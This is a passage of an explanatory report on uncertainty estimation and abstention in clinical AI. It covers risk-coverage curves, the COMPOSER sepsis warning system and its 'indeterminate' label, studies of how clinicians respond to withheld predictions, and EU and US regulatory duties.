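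*Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (Li and Engelhard, 2026) proposes abstaining from predicting a yes-or-no event whenever the risk interval contains the decision threshold. For the earlier sepsis patient, whose interval runs from 12% to 28%, the software would abstain at a threshold of 15% but not at 10%.

They also use the intervals to compare models. They pair each patient who had the event with each patient who didn't, and call the ranking confidently correct if the first patient's whole interval is above the second's, and ambiguous if the intervals overlap. Suppose two patients who developed sepsis had intervals of 30–50% and 15–35%, and two who did not had 5–10% and 20–40%. Two of the four pairs are confidently correct and two are ambiguous. The midpoints alone would rank three pairs correctly and one wrongly, and would not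 show that two of these rankings were doubtful.

### The curve of error against cases answered

To judge abstention, researchers rank the cases from most to least certain and plot the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. They usually call this the risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share of cases answered, not the share of outcomes inside an interval.

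Suppose a network classifies 1,000 heart recordings and gets 100 wrong:

| Recordings answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 most certain | 2 | 1.0% |
| 400 most certain | 8 | 2.0% |
| 600 most certain | 20 | 3.3% |
| 800 most certain | 50 | 6.3% |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. The average over these five points is 4.5%, compared with 10% if the uncertainty were unrelated to the errors. The area also falls when the network makes fewer mistakes, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty estimate alone.

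The curve doesn't show what happens to the withheld cases. If the network answers 800 recordings, clinicians have to read the other 200, on which it would have made 50 errors. If they misread 15% of these, they make 30 errors and the total falls from 100 to 80. If they misread 25%, the total stays at 100.

Rare events are another problem. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) reports an area of 0.015 for its method on lung cancer data in which 1.9% of people had the disease. Predicting "no cancer" for everyone and abstaining at random would give about 0.019. For colorectal cancer, the method's area was 0.044, while the same useless strategy would give about 0.026 if the test data had the same cancer rate as the full dataset. A hospital should therefore plot missed cases and false alarms separately.

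### What abstention costs

The most obvious drawback is the time clinicians spend reviewing uncertain predictions. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) lists an early study of diabetic eye disease that referred the 20% most uncertain decisions for further inspection. For a clinic with 1,000 images a week, that would be 200 referrals, or ten hours of a specialist's time at three minutes each. Waiting for this review may be harmless in eye screening, but a patient with suspected sepsis can't wait until a specialist is free.

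Abstention can also deprive some groups of the model's help. Suppose the software withholds predictions for 10% of 900 patients from a well-represented group and 40% of 100 patients from an underrepresented one. The overall rate is 13%, which looks acceptable despite the gap between the groups. Riley and colleagues give an example of a cancer model whose predictions are less certain for Black patients, which suggests that such gaps could arise in practice. Forcing equal abstention rates would mean giving the underrepresented group less reliable predictions. Training on more patients from that group is a better remedy, but until that happens the hospital should report abstentions and errors separately for each group.

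### How COMPOSER returns "indeterminate"

COMPOSER is a sepsis warning system that abstains when a patient's record looks unfamiliar. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed and tested it on 515,720 patients in the intensive care units and emergency departments of two US hospital systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). Every hour, it uses 40 clinical variables to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it.

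The network's first layer gives older measurements less weight. It multiplies a measurement taken δ hours ago by 2/(1 + exp(α²δ/24)), with a separate α learned for each variable. With α = 1, a new lactate value has a weight of 1, a six-hour-old value 0.88 and a day-old value 0.54. Because the inputs are standardized, a lower weight moves the value toward the variable's average.

The system then checks whether the record is familiar:

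1. The network condenses the patient's current record into a list of features.
2. The software compares these features with two reference sets of hourly records from the training data, one septic and one non-septic.
3. For each set, it calculates the share of reference records that are at least as unusual as the new one.
4. If this share is 5% or less for both sets, the result is "indeterminate". Otherwise, the network calculates a sepsis risk.

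Suppose each set contains 1,000 records. If 30 septic and 20 non-septic records are at least as unusual as the patient's, the shares are 3% and 2%, and the result is indeterminate. If the septic count is 80 instead of 30, the patient gets a risk score.

This check borrows its ranking of cases from conformal prediction, but it produces no interval and doesn't guarantee that the predicted risk is correct. If new records were exchangeable with the reference records, it would reject at most about 5% of them, but it rejected 14% to 25%, depending on the cohort. One likely reason is that the researchers selected the reference records partly for having few missing values and small prediction errors, so an ordinary but incomplete record can look unusual.

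| Unit | Septic records rejected | Non-septic records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 12.4–13.9% | 24.6–27.8% |
| Emergency department | 6.5–9.9% | 13.6–16.1% |

Most septic patients had at least some records that passed. In the median cohort, the system rejected every septic record for only 1.1% of septic patients.

In the second hospital system's intensive care units, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary network. In a 20-bed unit, that means fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the indeterminate label, but the ordinary network also lacked the layer that discounts old measurements. The check that assigns this label rejected only about a quarter of non-septic records, so it could have removed 85% of the false alarms only if they were heavily concentrated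 in that quarter.

The reported precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is also puzzling. It rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, but since about 3% of the hourly records were septic, a network with 0.296 false alarms per hour could have a precision of at most 9%. Alarms may have been counted differently for the two measures.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest, for example, singling out patients whose records have many missing values, so that staff could order more laboratory tests for them.

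*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that gathers more information when the risk score is close to the alarm threshold. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alarm directly. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, a language model extracts symptoms from the clinical notes, and a separate tool uses them to rank possible diagnoses. The alarm then sounds only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

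In 754 emergency visits after launch, precision was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for the original system, and both detected 70.8% of cases. Part of the gain may come from raising the direct alarm threshold from 0.6 to 0.75. But a simpler tool that used the same score range and considered only sepsis had a precision of 36.3%, so considering other diagnoses probably helped. These results cover alarm accuracy, not patient survival.

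### Did COMPOSER save lives?

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared deaths among septic patients at two San Diego emergency departments before and after COMPOSER's launch in December 2022. The study included 5,065 patients from the 23 months before the launch and 1,152 from the five months after. A nurse who opened the chart of a high-risk patient saw an alert with the main reasons for the score. Nurses responded to more than half of the alerts by choosing to notify a doctor immediately.

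The researchers fitted a time-series model to data from the earlier months to forecast what would have happened without COMPOSER. It accounted for season, patient numbers, COVID-19 and how ill the patients were. The forecast death rate was 11.4%, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%, but the actual rate was 9.5%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to about 22 fewer deaths. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments and tests for 53.4% of patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%.

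The death rate before launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the period after launch was mostly winter. A direct comparison of the two periods gives a fall of 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from a 2.7-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

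Even if COMPOSER did save lives, this design can't show that the uncertainty check contributed. The hospitals introduced the check together with the risk score, nurse alerts and staff training, and no patients received alerts from a version without it. The study also included only patients who had sepsis, so it couldn't measure the harm avoided by reducing false alarms, which is the check's main purpose. Boussina and colleagues call for randomized trials, but a trial would test the check only if it compared the same alerts with and without it.

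Their data on antibiotics have a similar weakness. For an 80-year-old man with typical values, their model predicts a 7.7-hour wait for antibiotics if the nurse notified a doctor and a 14.5-hour wait if the nurse suspected no infection. Nurses probably notified doctors about the patients who looked most obviously septic, and those patients would have received them sooner anyway.

### How clinicians respond to uncertainty

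Simulations of abstention usually assume that when the AI withholds a prediction, clinicians decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases had no AI predictions. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

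The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, which let them withhold every wrong prediction. To imitate an imperfect system, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld. For the conditions concerned, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding these predictions recovered part of the loss.

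However, clinicians who saw the message failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than they had without AI. This was especially true of those who had never used AI in their practice. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in this group had confirmed that it did not mean that. The order of the cases may also have contributed, because those without AI always came first. Still, a hospital can't assume that abstention is harmless, and a real system would also miss some wrong predictions.

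Displaying a score doesn't reliably prevent mistakes either. Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a network's classification and an uncertainty score. Six of the nine classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with those in 12 of 30 responses, which the researchers interpret as overreliance. But three of the six wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the scores encouraged agreement. The study also had no comparison without scores, so it can't show whether the scores helped.

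The experts then saw which parts of the image contributed most to the uncertainty. Like the vital-sign method described earlier, the method used here, egRUE, starts from reconstruction errors. It then weights each error by that input's importance to the prediction. If three inputs have errors of 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0 and importance weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weighted errors are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.10. The first input contributes most, even though the third has the largest error.

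These explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct classifications and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty. For wrong classifications with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed. Confidence rose in four responses, and in all four the experts said the explanation matched their own doubts. With five participants and no control group, this is weak evidence that explanations improve decisions. The explanations may be more useful for choosing the next measurement. In a lung cancer example, the input "smoker: yes" contributed the most uncertainty, and an oncologist said the model needed to know how much the man smoked.

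Other studies measured trust. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that showing dermatologists a low AI confidence barely changed their trust, with average scores of 6.95 and 6.96. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, however, nine physicians trusted a network's outlines more when they also saw its uncertainty. Their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds per case. The display should lower trust in bad outlines, but these averages don't show whether it did. If it didn't, the faster review could be a disadvantage.

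Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, cite research in which clinicians struggled to interpret uncertainty or ignored it. One doctor may find a confidence of 0.7 reliable enough while another does not. It is therefore safer to tell staff what to do at a given level of uncertainty, such as repeat a measurement, and to test that instruction on cases where the model is wrong.

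### Legal duties and advice

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US guidance imposes a general duty to report the uncertainty of each patient's prediction.

The AI Act is binding, and Hekler and Buettner expect most healthcare AI to count as high-risk under it. Makers of high-risk systems must have them assessed before sale and supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks, input data and performance for particular patient groups. Hekler and Buettner add that makers should use uncertainty quantification to communicate the limits of performance. That is their interpretation. Article 13, which covers the instructions, doesn't require a bound on each prediction, so a maker could comply by reporting accuracy for the system as a whole.

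An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission's original proposal set the later date for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. According to Hekler and Buettner, it covers a device's whole lifetime and includes uncertainty quantification in monitoring after sale. FDA guidance is advisory, but the agency can ask for more evidence when it reviews a device. Makers should check whether a later version has replaced the draft. About 97% of AI devices reach the US market by showing that they are similar to an existing device, which may not report any bounds.

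Some decision-support software isn't legally a medical device in the United States. To qualify for this exemption, it must meet several conditions, including letting clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyzes medical images or signals such as an ECG can't qualify. Hekler and Buettner list a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic as exempt from review before sale, so clinicians can use a sepsis score without the FDA having examined its uncertainty.

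Harris and colleagues make the clearest call for uncertainty on every prediction in their July 2026 guide to pulse signals from wearables. They call a prediction incomplete without a quantitative statement of its uncertainty, and they want makers to validate that statement. The guide is only advice from an EU-funded research project, so a hospital that wants such bounds should write them into its purchase contract.

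### Questions for a reviewer

- Which decision is the bound meant to inform, and is it a range for the outcome or for the risk?
- What did the developers vary to estimate the uncertainty: only the random seed, or also the training patients, the method and the hospital?
- How many patients, rather than recordings, did they use to set the width?
- What were the coverage and width for new patients at other hospitals, and in groups that staff can identify at the time of the prediction?
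- What happens to the bound when a sensor fails or a laboratory value has the wrong unit?
- How often does the software abstain in each patient group, and who takes over those cases?
- How many events does it miss, both among the cases it answers and among those it withholds?
- Did clinicians make better decisions with the bound than with the same prediction alone, including when the prediction was wrong?
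- Who checks the bounds after launch, and what result would make the hospital switch the model off?
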